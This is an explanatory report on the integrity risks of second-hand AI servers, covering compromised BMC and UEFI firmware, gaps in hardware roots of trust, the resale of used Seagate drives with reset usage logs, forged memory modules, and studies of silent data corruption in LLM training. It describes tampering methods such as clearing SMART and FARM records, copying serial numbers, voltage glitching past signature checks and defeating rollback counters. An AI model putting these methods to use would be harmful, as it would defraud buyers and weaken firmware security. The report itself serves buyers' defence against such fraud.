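The most direct way to bypass a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) is to rewrite its firmware chip while the BMC is off. A technician first disconnects the server from mains power, because the BMC runs whenever the power supply has current. They then connect a programming device to the flash chip, copy its contents for later examination, write a genuine version, and read the chip again to check that the two match. Because the old firmware isn't running, it can't block the write or falsify the comparison.

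Writing firmware directly to the chip is a much stronger method than an ordinary update, but it depends on having the right file. A manufacturer's download may not be a copy of what belongs on the chip. The Black Hat presentation describes how HPE began to encrypt its iLO 5 updates, which the controller decrypts during installation. An owner cannot simply write such a file to the chip or compare it byte by byte with the chip's contents. The chip also contains settings and accounts, and replacing only the firmware would leave hidden code of the kind Moore found. Erasing everything removes that code, but the technician may then have to restore data specific to that board.

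Fitting a new chip may not work either. Some processors share a secret key with their flash chip so that nobody can return the stored data to an earlier state. *Hello Again* (2026), a study of laptops, reports that when one of these chips failed, the researchers did not know its key and the Intel processor would not accept a different one. Some server models may use the same scheme, so a workshop should check before removing a chip.

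A clean BMC can also be reinfected from elsewhere in the server. *Modchips of the State* explains that on many systems the BMC is connected to the chip that stores the UEFI, so that administrators can update the UEFI remotely. An infected BMC could use that connection to install altered UEFI firmware. Altered UEFI firmware can also attack the BMC, through the internal channel that Eclypsium used in the Cloudborne test. The safest course is to rewrite both firmware chips before either the BMC or the main processor starts.

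The UEFI, a server's start-up firmware, needs separate attention. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in UEFI firmware that most server makers use, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

Rewriting both chips leaves the firmware on the server's other components unchanged. Moore warns that the BMC requests descriptions from components on its management bus and accepts the replies without authenticating them. A second-hand riser card, which holds expansion cards, or a network card with faulty firmware could therefore attack the BMC from inside the chassis. This is a particular concern in refurbished machines with parts from several sources. Writing every chip by hand would take a long time even for one server, and a buyer with 30 would probably limit the work to the BMC and UEFI,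 or to machines they had reason to suspect.

### Checking the firmware at every start

A hardware root of trust addresses the same problem without a technician. It starts from something an attacker cannot easily change, such as code the chip maker fixed permanently during manufacture. In a server with a platform root of trust, a separate component checks the other components' firmware before letting them start. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes an open-source version of this design called OpenPRoT. If the check covers all of the BMC's firmware, altered code never runs and so cannot display a false version number. The check also runs every time the server starts, whereas a technician with a programming device cleans the server once.

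A root of trust protects only the firmware it checks. Supermicro advertised one for the BMC on one of the boards that Binarly tested, but Ivanov found that it verified only the bootloader, the small program that starts the rest. The BMC did not authenticate its operating system kernel at start-up, so Binarly's altered kernel ran whether or not the owner had switched the feature on. A buyer who reads "root of trust" in a specification should ask which parts of the firmware it checks and whether the feature is enabled.

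A root of trust also accepts anything the manufacturer has signed, including old versions with known flaws. HPE's iLO 5 has a hardware root of trust, but Eclypsium still considered it vulnerable if an attacker could downgrade the firmware. Rollback protection is meant to prevent downgrades by storing a minimum version number and refusing anything older. *Hello Again* shows that this protection can fail too. On AMD laptops, a cheap device placed between the processor and its flash chip could stop the rollback counter from advancing, so an attacker could restore earlier data any number of times. The attack requires opening the case, which refurbishers do routinely but which rarely happens while a computer is in use.

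The root of trust can also have faults. *Mjolnir* used AI agents to search the firmware and circuit designs of several roots of trust for vulnerabilities, and found some. A firmware update cannot fix every fault in a root of trust. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract a root secret from one generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, and new firmware cannot make a leaked secret confidential again. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) notes that methods for confirming a device's return to a trusted state depend on the same keys and hardware as the root of trust.

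On GPUs and other AI chips, the buyer depends mostly on the manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that an AI chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed by its maker, which makes it hard for a previous owner to leave altered code behind. But on a chip without the right protection, briefly disturbing the supply voltage can make the signature check pass when it should fail. Secure boot also prevents buyers from writing their own replacement firmware, so a second owner who suspects a GPU can install what the manufacturer provides, ask the manufacturer for help or replace the part.

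## What investigations of resold parts found about false histories

A server can have genuine, up-to-date firmware and still contain parts that are older or cheaper than the seller claims. In early 2025, hundreds of people who had paid for new Seagate hard drives, mostly data-centre models, discovered that their drives had already run for years.

### How buyers noticed

*Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*, from the German technology site heise online, describes the first known complaint, which came from a reader. In January 2025 he bought two 14-terabyte drives from an online retailer. The casings had slight damage, but the drives passed their self-tests. Their usage counters also looked normal in SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology), the standard health record that drives keep. A few days later he used a free program to read a second log, which Seagate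 calls Field Accessible Reliability Metrics (FARM). It showed that the drives had run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. He ordered replacements from another dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours, or about two and a half years of continuous use.

Reporters at the site then placed an undercover order with the second dealer. The dealer cancelled it, saying its own quality control had found that the goods were used.

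heise online followed the case in two series of articles, *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* and *Hard disk fraud*. The number of readers reporting suspect drives rose from about 50 to more than 100, and eventually to more than 250. The FARM logs generally recorded 15,000 to 50,000 hours of use, with an average above 25,000. One reader had bought a storage box containing eight used disks. Complaints also came from Switzerland, Austria, Britain, the United States and several other countries.

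Buying from a well-known shop did not protect these customers. Readers initially named a dozen dealers, five of which were on Seagate's list of certified partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate responds to fraudulent hard drives scandal*. The retailer Alternate told heise online that it had bought its drives as new from established German suppliers, and that the suppliers had not known the drives were used either. Most dealers took the drives back. Later in 2025, a customer of another retailer, Proshop, received drives with almost 20,000 hours of use. Proshop had decided to buy only from official distributors, but it told heise online that its automated purchasing system had apparently let through ten drives from an unofficial one.

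### Where the disks came from

Nobody has publicly traced the drives to their first owners. heise online suspected that they came from operators in China who had used them to earn Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for setting aside disk space. Storage in the Chia network fell from about 34 exabytes in summer 2024 to about 19 in early 2025, as earning the currency stopped being profitable. The drop equals roughly a million 16-terabyte disks. Seagate has more than 40% of the hard disk market, so the site estimated that Chia operators could have discarded over 400,000 Seagate drives. One buyer wrote in a forum that Seagate had traced his drive to a Chinese company.

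This evidence is circumstantial, and the estimate covers all drives that may have left the Chia network, whether or not anyone resold them fraudulently. A Seagate representative told the British publication Blocks & Files that most of the drives instead came from computer makers or a cloud provider that had retired them. Seagate later clarified that it did not suspect the computer makers of fraud, and believed they had sold used drives legally and someone later in the supply chain had disguised them. Each account could be true of some of the drives. Seagate's is more relevant to buyers of AI servers, because those servers also reach the used market when large operators retire them.

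heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* describes how Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided one workshop near Kuala Lumpur in May 2025. They found six men and almost 700 Seagate drives in a storeroom. The men reset the drives' SMART counters, cleaned and relabelled the drives, and sold them through two large shopping sites. They also sold cheap desktop disks as a more expensive model for surveillance systems. Seagate believes the workshop's drives came from China, which fits the Chia theory but does not link the workshop to the German dealers.

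The workshop also had drives from Western Digital and Toshiba, some still in the machine that reset the counters. Those makers' drives have no equivalent of the FARM log, so buyers have much more trouble proving the fraud. Seagate's customers had a second log to check, so the large number of complaints about Seagate doesn't show that other brands are safer.

### How sellers got past each check

At first the sellers reset only SMART, which Seagate confirmed is possible. A buyer could catch them by comparing the running times in SMART and FARM, which should be equally low on a new drive. Seagate created FARM to help operators of large fleets predict failures, according to *Introduction to HDD Field Accessible Reliability Metrics* (Burnett and Shumway, 2021). On drives with the common SATA connection, FARM contains about 170 measurements, some for the whole drive and some for each head that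 reads and writes the disks.

Drives then turned up with altered serial numbers. heise online reported in *Ironwolf also affected* that the sellers had copied the numbers of newer drives, so Seagate's website showed a warranty until 2029. The drives' FARM logs still showed the real production date and several thousand hours of use. A Seagate support employee told one buyer that the drive with that number had first gone to a customer in the United States.

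Some sellers also changed the hours in FARM. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* reports this for 20-terabyte drives, where comparing FARM with SMART no longer revealed anything. Seagate explained that FARM takes its figures from several internal logs. Somebody with enough knowledge can clear those logs, which changes FARM too, so the same person could rewrite both records even though they had looked independent.

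Buyers still had some clues left:

- The sellers had not reset the hours of the individual heads. Anyone checking these had to be careful, because the program most people used displayed them in seconds. A drive with ten hours of use would show 36,000, which looks like four years.
- A production date more than six months before the sale was a reason to look closer.
- Some stickers were missing or sat too low. On a genuine sticker, the barcode opens Seagate's warranty page with the serial number already filled in, and on the counterfeits the buyer had to type it.
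- The casing of some models has a year moulded into it. This is a weaker clue, since the reporters owned a drive whose casing was more than three years older than its printed date.

With enough effort, a seller could presumably deal with these as well, but not all sellers did. When the Proshop drives turned up months later, an ordinary check still showed their operating hours.

### When to believe a usage record

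A usage record is weak evidence of a device's history if the person holding the device can rewrite it. A seller has little reason to add hours to a drive's record, so a buyer can usually believe a high figure. A low figure is less reliable, because a dishonest seller of a worn drive could show the same figure as an honest seller of a fresh one. Disagreement between two records is a strong sign that something is wrong, but agreement proves little if one person could have changed both.

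A copy of a drive's log stored elsewhere is much better evidence than the log on the drive, because a refurbisher who resets the drive cannot alter the first owner's archive. Burnett and Shumway recommend that operators collect the FARM log every day, and some large customers send theirs to Seagate. A buyer who gets the figures directly from the first owner can compare them with those on the drive, though few sellers may be willing or able to arrange this.

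Such records can help predict failures as well as settle the price. Burnett and Shumway describe a model trained on daily logs to predict which drives would fail within seven days. In the test data, it caught 694 of 1,928 failures and falsely flagged only 0.16% of the healthy drives. Clearing the logs therefore makes it harder for the next owner to predict a failure.

A cleared log doesn't prove fraud, because Seagate itself resets both SMART and FARM on the used drives it refurbishes. It sells them with a green-bordered label and a six-month warranty, and etches the word "recertified" and the serial number into the drive, according to Seagate's *The second-hand hard drive market* (2025). Core 4's salesperson openly advertised disks with about 20,000 hours of use, not far below the average for the drives in the fraud. The German sales were fraudulent because somebody hid the use from the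 customer. Even after an honest reset, a third owner can see only the hours since the refurbishment and has to rely on the label for the rest.

### The same question for each part of a server

All of this evidence concerns disks, and it doesn't show how common false histories are for AI servers. It doesn't show this for disks either, because the site counted readers who complained and nobody knows how many drives the dealers sold. Deception over used servers would also be different, since buyers already know the parts have been used. A dishonest seller would instead understate how heavily the parts had been used or hide that some had been replaced.

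A small cloud that buys a server without drives and fits new ones could be sold used drives as new, as happened in the Seagate fraud. AI servers mostly use solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in chips instead of on spinning disks. heise online's *Before Black Friday* warns that dubious sellers pass off used SSDs as new too. SSDs normally count their running hours and the amount of data written to them, but a seller with the right tools may be able to reset these counters. In 2021 Burnett and Shumway said that Seagate did not yet offer FARM on SSDs, so a buyer may have no second log to compare with the counters. A worn drive can fail and destroy a training run's saved progress.

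Leftover data is sometimes the better evidence of a drive's history. *No end in sight*, from heise online, reports that in 2026 the data recovery company Attingo bought external disks sold as new and found remnants of older files on them. The disk inside one of them dated from 2009. Attingo also recovered data from a disk that had been honestly described as refurbished, so a seller who describes a disk accurately may still not have erased it properly.

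**Memory.** Each memory module has a small chip from which the server reads the module's maker, size, speed and serial number. A workshop can often rewrite this chip, which does not normally record hours of use. In August 2026 a buyer removed the metal cover from a used module with a Kingston DDR5 label and found chips of the previous generation, DDR4, soldered underneath. Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026) mentions soldering residue and unused contacts on the board. The forger had also put a plausible Micron code on the chips, and according to the headline of Dexter's *Мошенники научились маскировать DDR4 под DDR5* (2026), the markings look real.

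That fake was one module for a home computer, and it did not work, so a server's owner would have noticed one like it on the first day. A module that works but has weak chips would be harder to spot and could cause silent data corruption. Because of the memory shortage, smaller laptop and phone makers now have to test for fake chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

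A network card typically stores its model, serial number and network address in its own memory, next to its firmware. The owner can read them with the maker's software, and someone with the right tools can often change them. A card slower than the one listed would delay the whole training run, but the buyer can detect it by measuring its speed under load. A swapped card also brings firmware from an unknown source, which the speed test would not detect.

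The server's management controller can usually read each power supply's make, model and serial number, which are also printed on a label. A workshop could replace the label and perhaps alter the stored details. A weaker or worn unit may run an idle server without trouble but fail when all eight GPUs work at once. The likely result is lost time, with little danger to the model's weights.

**GPUs.** The records on a GPU are harder to falsify than those on a disk, at least for an ordinary administrator. The NVIDIA command that displays each GPU's model, serial number and memory errors can also reset the recent error count, but it cannot clear the lifetime count on the A100, H100 or newer GPUs. These GPUs can also replace a failing row of memory with a spare, and they record each replacement in storage on the GPU board, according to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*. Older models stop using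 a section of memory after one serious error or two minor ones at the same address. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* says they also store the list of retired sections on the board.

A buyer should read these figures, but they count faults, not hours of use. A GPU that ran at full load for four years without a memory error could show the same figures as one kept as a spare for that time. The limit on clearing the lifetime count applies only to NVIDIA's command, so a workshop that can replace chips might get around it, or move a GPU to a different board and leave the old record behind.

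About a dozen companies in China repair H100s, A100s and other NVIDIA chips outside NVIDIA's own channels, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One repairs up to 500 GPUs a month, has a test room for 256 servers, and charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. The companies diagnose and repair memory faults and circuit boards and replace broken parts, often on GPUs that have run around the clock for years. NVIDIA says that only it and its authorised partners can provide the service customers need, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. A GPU that one of these companies has repaired and tested under load may be a better purchase than an untested one. The buyer needs to know what the workshop replaced and how it tested the result, but won't get that information from a later seller who describes the GPU as never repaired.

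**Labels.** A chassis sticker is poor evidence for any of these parts. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moved them onto dummy Supermicro servers. The dummies then allegedly passed inspections, including an audit by the US Commerce Department, while the real machines were in China. The alleged aim was to evade export controls, not to cheat a buyer, but a dishonest reseller could use the same trick.

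A buyer should therefore compare the serial number on each part's sticker with the one the part reports electronically and the one in the seller's paperwork. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a repair, but the seller should be able to explain it. A match offers limited reassurance because the disk sellers changed electronic serial numbers too. It is stronger evidence if the numbers also match a record that no reseller could have edited, such as a platform certificate, which is the manufacturer's signed list of the parts it installed.

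## What studies of faulty machines show about training

A GPU can have the right serial number and a clean memory-error record and still cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal. Outsiders rarely get to study machines with this problem, because operators take them out of service once they find the fault. But since 2025, researchers at Amazon and ByteDance have published experiments on faulty machines, and other groups have imitated the faults on healthy ones.

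### Why a faulty GPU can pass a test

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes lasting GPU faults to factory flaws, wear, and weak spots that fail early in use. In the simplest kind of fault, one point in a circuit sticks at 0 or 1. Damage can also slow a circuit slightly, so that it misses its timing deadline only at certain voltages or clock speeds. This kind of fault is intermittent, and the heavy load of training can trigger it in a chip that passed its factory tests.

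GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes, but these codes don't check the arithmetic. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs that had corrupted data at ByteDance. They found no relation between a GPU's memory-error count and its wrong results. Temperature, clock speed and status registers looked the same as on healthy GPUs. A clean memory-error record on a used H100 is therefore poor evidence that the GPU computes correctly.

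Whether the GPUs made errors also depended on the number format. The researchers tested matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, in several formats on four of the GPUs. All four gave correct answers in both 16-bit formats, the usual choice for training language models, and made errors only in other formats. A test limited to the 16-bit formats would therefore have missed the faults in all four.

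Even a calculation that can expose a fault may go wrong only occasionally. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a ByteDance GPU that they knew to be faulty, and only one run produced a different result. If that rate held, a set of ten test runs would miss the fault about 82% of the time. The researchers traced the error to a matrix multiplication that failed only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. Where the correct answer was about −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

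Standard diagnostics missed most of these faulty GPUs. The chip vendor's tests, which take hours, caught two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tried, and the three offline tools that Zheng and colleagues compared caught between 20% and 37.5% of their cases. An earlier ByteDance study found that vendor diagnostics caught about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to screening, since all eight machines had passed stress tests before they joined the cluster. The low figures therefore describe faults that remain after screening, and the same tests would probably catch a larger share on unscreened used servers.

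A restart can also hide a fault. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test immediately after a restart, then corrupted data again a month later. A refurbisher could restart such a machine, test it properly and sell it in good faith before the fault returned. *GUARD* notes that many tests check only for correct results, so they often miss a GPU that is merely slow.

### How one cloud checks its machines

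Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained faulty machines from the routine checks of a cloud computing platform. Each machine, or node, is a server with several AI accelerators, a term that covers GPUs and similar chips. The accelerators have already gone through tests at the manufacturer and after assembly. When the cloud installs a node in a data centre, it runs three further kinds of test:

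- The accelerators exchange data with one another under heavy load.
- The computing units run stress tests.
- The node trains a small language model, and the cloud compares the outputs with correct values that it calculated in advance.

The training test works because the software fixes the order of every operation. A healthy node therefore produces the same output each time, down to the last bit, so any difference indicates corruption.

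The cloud provider retests every node that a customer returns, even if the customer noticed nothing wrong. An operator that does this has a recent test result for each node it retires, which would help a buyer if the seller passed it on.

The cloud provider cannot test a node while a customer is using it, and a large training run can last for months. A node that starts to fail during the run may keep corrupting data until the run ends. Ma and colleagues confirmed that some of their faulty nodes had passed the checks at first and failed them after use in training.

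### Fifteen faulty nodes

The researchers paired each of 15 faulty nodes with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at once. All the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty node. They measured the differences in individual parts of the model, in a single training step, and over a whole training period.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. During training, data moves forward through the layers to produce a prediction. The software then works backward to calculate how each weight contributed to the prediction's error. The researchers compared the faulty node's output with the correct output for every part, in both directions. They then replaced the faulty values with the correct ones so that one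 error could not cause the next.

The mismatch rate, which is the share of output numbers that differed from the healthy node's, was highest for forward attention on Node 11, at 2.9%. Node 15's highest rate for any part was about 7 in a quadrillion. Nodes 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in this setting, although they had failed the cloud's tests. Errors often came in bursts, with long correct stretches between them. In Node 9's worst steps, the wrong numbers were off by more than 100 times the correct value on average.

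For the second level, the researchers measured errors in the gradient, the list of corrections that a training step makes to the weights. They reset the faulty node's weights after every step and expressed the size of each error as a percentage of the correct gradient's size. The largest was 5.1%, again on Node 11.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate on faulty nodes while training a model the size of Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion weights, from scratch for 2,500 steps. The loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, stayed almost the same as on the healthy node, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's. Node 13 made no errors until about step 450, and then its weights began to drift quickly too. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most nodes, regardless of how often the nodes made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that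 an error pushes training onto a slightly different path, and ordinary training then carries the weights further apart. This makes the resulting model different but not necessarily worse.

The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, meaning that they trained it further for a particular task. They did this separately for six sets of questions. The results for six of the nodes show how poorly the error rate predicted the damage:

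| Node | Highest mismatch rate in any part | Largest gradient error ratio | Fine-tuning on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 0.051 | Accuracy at most one percentage point below the healthy node's |
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.010 | Accuracy at most one percentage point below the healthy node's |
| 6 | 1.7 in a billion | 0.004 | Zero accuracy on two tasks |
| 3 | No errors | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Different answers on five tasks, with accuracy up to 2.8 points lower |
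| 2 and 12 | No errors | 0.002 | Same answers as the healthy node on all six tasks |

Node 11 made errors at roughly 17 million times the rate of Node 6, yet it produced good models, while Node 6 ruined two. On one of those two tasks, a reading test called CosmosQA, the model scored 56% before fine-tuning and 91% after fine-tuning on the healthy node. Node 6's loss jumped near the end of that run, too late for its model to recover. Nodes 4 and 7 had similar jumps in the middle of the run, and their models recovered.

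A model that scores zero is easy to spot. The smaller differences were mostly harmless. Excluding Node 6's two failures, training on a faulty node changed fewer answers on five of the six tasks than reshuffling the training data did on a healthy node. Tests of used machines can miss faults, since someone could have fine-tuned six models on either Node 2 or Node 12 and found nothing wrong.

In the first experiment, constant checking kept Node 14's accelerators from running at full speed, which probably prevented some errors. The node rarely made a mistake in that experiment, but it was wrong at every step when the researchers compared only the gradients. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect when they added detailed monitoring to two faulty GPUs and their error rates fell. A machine may therefore pass a test that leaves its chips partly idle, yet fail under real work.

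Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one node, so the fault could affect the whole calculation. In a cluster, a faulty node contributes only part of each gradient, which dilutes small errors. But a very large error still reaches every other node when the nodes combine their results.

### When the same fault does more harm

Three of these researchers, Pei, Lausen and Karypis, then tested 12 faulty nodes under different training conditions (*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, 2025). With cautious settings, no faulty node finished with a loss more than 0.5% above the healthy node's. They then multiplied the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, by ten. At this rate, five nodes did clearly worse than the healthy one, and training broke down altogether on one node. The healthy node achieved its lowest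 loss at the higher rate, so an engineer might well choose that rate.

The stage of training mattered too. When training started from a copy of the model that a healthy node had trained for 2,000 steps, the same high learning rate did almost no damage, and the worst faulty node finished only 0.05% above the healthy one. A suspect machine may therefore be less dangerous late in a run than at the start.

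Some faults appeared only when the machines trained larger models. One node made no errors on a narrow model but did on a model twice as wide. Another trained the researchers' standard model perfectly, then produced "not a number" values on a wider one. These values represent undefined results and can spread through a calculation, making its results unusable. Skipping the affected steps did not save the run. Pei and colleagues suggest that larger models use more of the chip's capacity and produce more extreme numbers. A small cloud that tests its used servers with a small model could therefore miss a fault that a customer's larger model would trigger.

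### Faults added on purpose

Faulty nodes are scarce, and researchers cannot choose when or where the nodes make errors. In 2026, two research groups therefore added faults to healthy hardware and tested ways to limit the damage.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one NVIDIA L40S GPU and restored each bit immediately afterwards, so each error affected a single operation.

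Only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. The exponent sets a stored number's scale, so one flipped bit there can make the number enormously larger or smaller. Errors did far more damage in the backward calculation than in the forward one because they went directly into the gradient.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard in training software, can make one kind of error worse. It scales an oversized gradient down to a fixed limit. If an error makes the gradient's size infinite, the scaling turns every correction into zero and the step's work is lost. In a cluster, that could be the work of thousands of GPUs.

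Frequent faults did much more harm than rare ones. Without faults, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. The loss was 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.30 with faults at one step in a thousand.

To catch harmful errors, Altenbernd and colleagues monitored how much each step changed the weights. Their software repeats a step when

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

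Here ΔR is the change in update size since the previous step, μ is the average such change early in training, and ΔG is the increase in the gradient's size. The researchers set the sensitivity, α, to 0.05. A jump in the gradient lowers the threshold for raising an alarm. In 10,000-step runs, faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The two larger models also recovered fully. The check slowed training by about 1%. Without it, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps.

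In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model need protection. They flipped four bits in each of many randomly chosen numbers, first in two small models with 135 million and 124 million weights. The most lasting damage came from errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that attention uses to decide which words to relate. These errors barely changed the loss at first, so someone watching only the loss would probably miss them. Most other errors in the forward calculation caused larger jumps in the loss that faded.

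Their protection has three parts:

- The software calculates the queries and keys twice and compares a short fingerprint of each result.
- It compares how much the numbers grow within selected layers on different GPUs, and repeats the step if one GPU stands out.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward calculation and divides the gradients by the same amount afterwards. Gradients are usually tiny, and a flipped exponent bit tends to make a tiny number much larger. In a larger number, the same flip is more likely to shrink it, which does less damage.

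Xia and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, using six A100s. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training collapsed. Protected training finished within 0.001 of the normal loss, and ran 1.65% slower on the Llama model and 6.76% slower on Qwen. In the same tests, their version of Altenbernd's method slowed training by 11% to 12%, compared with the 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues measured, so the slowdown evidently depends a great deal on the setup.

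### How injected faults differ from real ones

In both studies, the researchers switched the fault off before repeating a step, but a defective GPU keeps its fault. Every corruption that Lei and colleagues detected at ByteDance came from a GPU that later produced errors again. Repeating a calculation on such a GPU will often reveal the fault, because the errors come and go, but not if the GPU makes the same mistake twice. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied produced errors in every replay, and others in as few as one in 100 million. Repeating a step can correct that step, but the owner still has to find and replace the GPU.

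Real errors also appear in more places than injected ones. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into matrix multiplication, where language models spend much of their computing time. Ordinary matrix multiplication accounted for only about 17% of the first errors found on the GPUs in Zheng's study. Ma and colleagues checked matrix multiplications with a well-known checksum method, which detected little except on Node 14. They thought the errors might be too small for the method to detect, might arise outside matrix multiplication, or might become rarer because the check slowed the chips.

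Researchers who inject faults know exactly what they changed, which makes cause and effect much clearer. But they use unrealistically high fault rates to get results in a reasonable time, as Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures show which errors are dangerous and whether a remedy can work, but a buyer cannot use them to estimate the damage from a typical faulty GPU.

Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, came closer to real hardware by simulating faults in the H100's circuit design. They recorded more than 6,000 error patterns and used them in 7,664 training runs, each with one lasting fault. Models generally withstood rare errors, but faults in some circuits and number formats made training collapse even at moderate error rates. This fits the contrast between Nodes 6 and 11, where the number of errors was a poor predictor of the harm.

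### Finding the faulty GPU in a working cluster

Corruption often looks like a software problem, and engineers can spend days or weeks searching for a bug. Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance started ten training runs from the same saved model on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two. It then jumped in four of the remaining six, at a different step each time. A software bug would normally appear at the same point in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline.

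ByteDance now uses a system called SDCHunter to find faulty GPUs when training goes wrong. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares fingerprints of their results. This identifies a suspect group of machines, and training can resume without them within an hour. A more detailed comparison then finds the faulty GPU. The system has found 40 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by less than 4% in tests.

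SDCHunter starts its search only after something visibly goes wrong. Lei and colleagues built AEGIS to look for corruption continuously. It makes quick checks during training and repeats suspicious calculations while a GPU would otherwise be idle. Across 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible failure. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed.

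### Whether the risk grows with age

The most direct evidence on age comes from Zheng and colleagues. Of their confirmed cases of corruption, 25% appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, 25% in the first two months and another 10% within six months. The remaining 40% appeared after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the computing circuits.

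These percentages show when ByteDance found the faults. Calculating a failure rate at each age would also require the number of GPUs in service at that age. Some of the late cases may have been old defects that a new model triggered for the first time. The timeline also ends at about one year, whereas a used A100 may be five years old.

AEGIS found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. ByteDance seems to have removed faulty GPUs faster than new ones appeared, at least in that period. If so, a cluster whose owner has long searched for corruption may be a better source of used GPUs than a younger one whose owner has not.

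Titan, a former supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, provides a much longer record. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years over six years and found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. A later analysis of the same data, *SSH-Net* (2026), covers 19,319 GPUs. About 16% of them first failed with a memory error that the hardware could detect but not correct, and about 6% first failed by losing contact with the main processor. GPUs at the top of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom.

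Titan's GPUs differed in production batch as well as age. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) excludes the new batch because it was expected to fail differently from the old one. A buyer would therefore learn more from a GPU's production batch and cooling history than from its age alone. Titan's GPUs were also several generations older than the A100. Both kinds of failure were visible, so these figures do not measure silent corruption.

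### From these machines to used ones

None of the faulty machines in these studies came from a reseller. Ma's nodes were on loan from the cloud provider, which was repairing them and returning them to service. The experiments show how a defective machine can damage a training run, whoever owns it, but they do not show that used servers have such defects more often than new ones.

Used servers could be either more or less faulty than new ones. An operator may sell the machines that gave it the most trouble, and a used GPU has had more time to wear. But years of work will have exposed many early defects, and an operator that tests its machines as thoroughly as Ma's cloud may also have repaired or removed the bad ones before a sale.

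ByteDance's AEGIS found one faulty GPU for about every 2.7 million GPU-hours. The 30-server cluster that Core 4 Solutions offered has 240 GPUs, which would total about 2.1 million GPU-hours in a year of continuous use. At ByteDance's rate, its owner would find another faulty GPU roughly every 15 months. Meta's rate was similar. It blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

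Both companies could have missed some faults, and ByteDance had screened its GPUs beforehand, so an unscreened cluster might have a higher fault rate. If used GPUs became faulty five times as often as ByteDance's, the 240-GPU cluster would have about four cases a year. The factor of five is only an illustration, because none of these studies compares used GPUs with new ones.

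## What contracts and law give a second owner

The owner of a 240-GPU cluster who finds a faulty GPU every year or so will want a replacement, and will need new firmware whenever someone publishes a flaw in the servers' BMCs. The first owner may have had a contract that covered both. Before paying, a buyer should find out whether any of that coverage transfers with the machines and, if not, what the law or the refurbisher offers.

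### What ends when the server changes hands

NVIDIA sells support as an "entitlement" with a start date, an end date and an activation key. According to NVIDIA's guide to enterprise support, an entitlement belongs to a company, which cannot transfer it, and NVIDIA may end it when the product passes to someone else. The terms are stricter for GPU Expert Support, a troubleshooting service, which ends when the hardware changes hands, under NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025). A seller who advertises "two years of NVIDIA support remaining" therefore probably cannot deliver it without NVIDIA's agreement.

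Losing support affects a server's integrity because customers use the same online portal to get help and firmware. They also use it to receive alerts about new releases and to request replacement hardware, which NVIDIA provides only after an engineer has confirmed the customer's entitlement. An owner without access may learn of a flaw late and run vulnerable firmware for longer. If a GPU fails, that owner may have to buy a used replacement whose history is also unknown.

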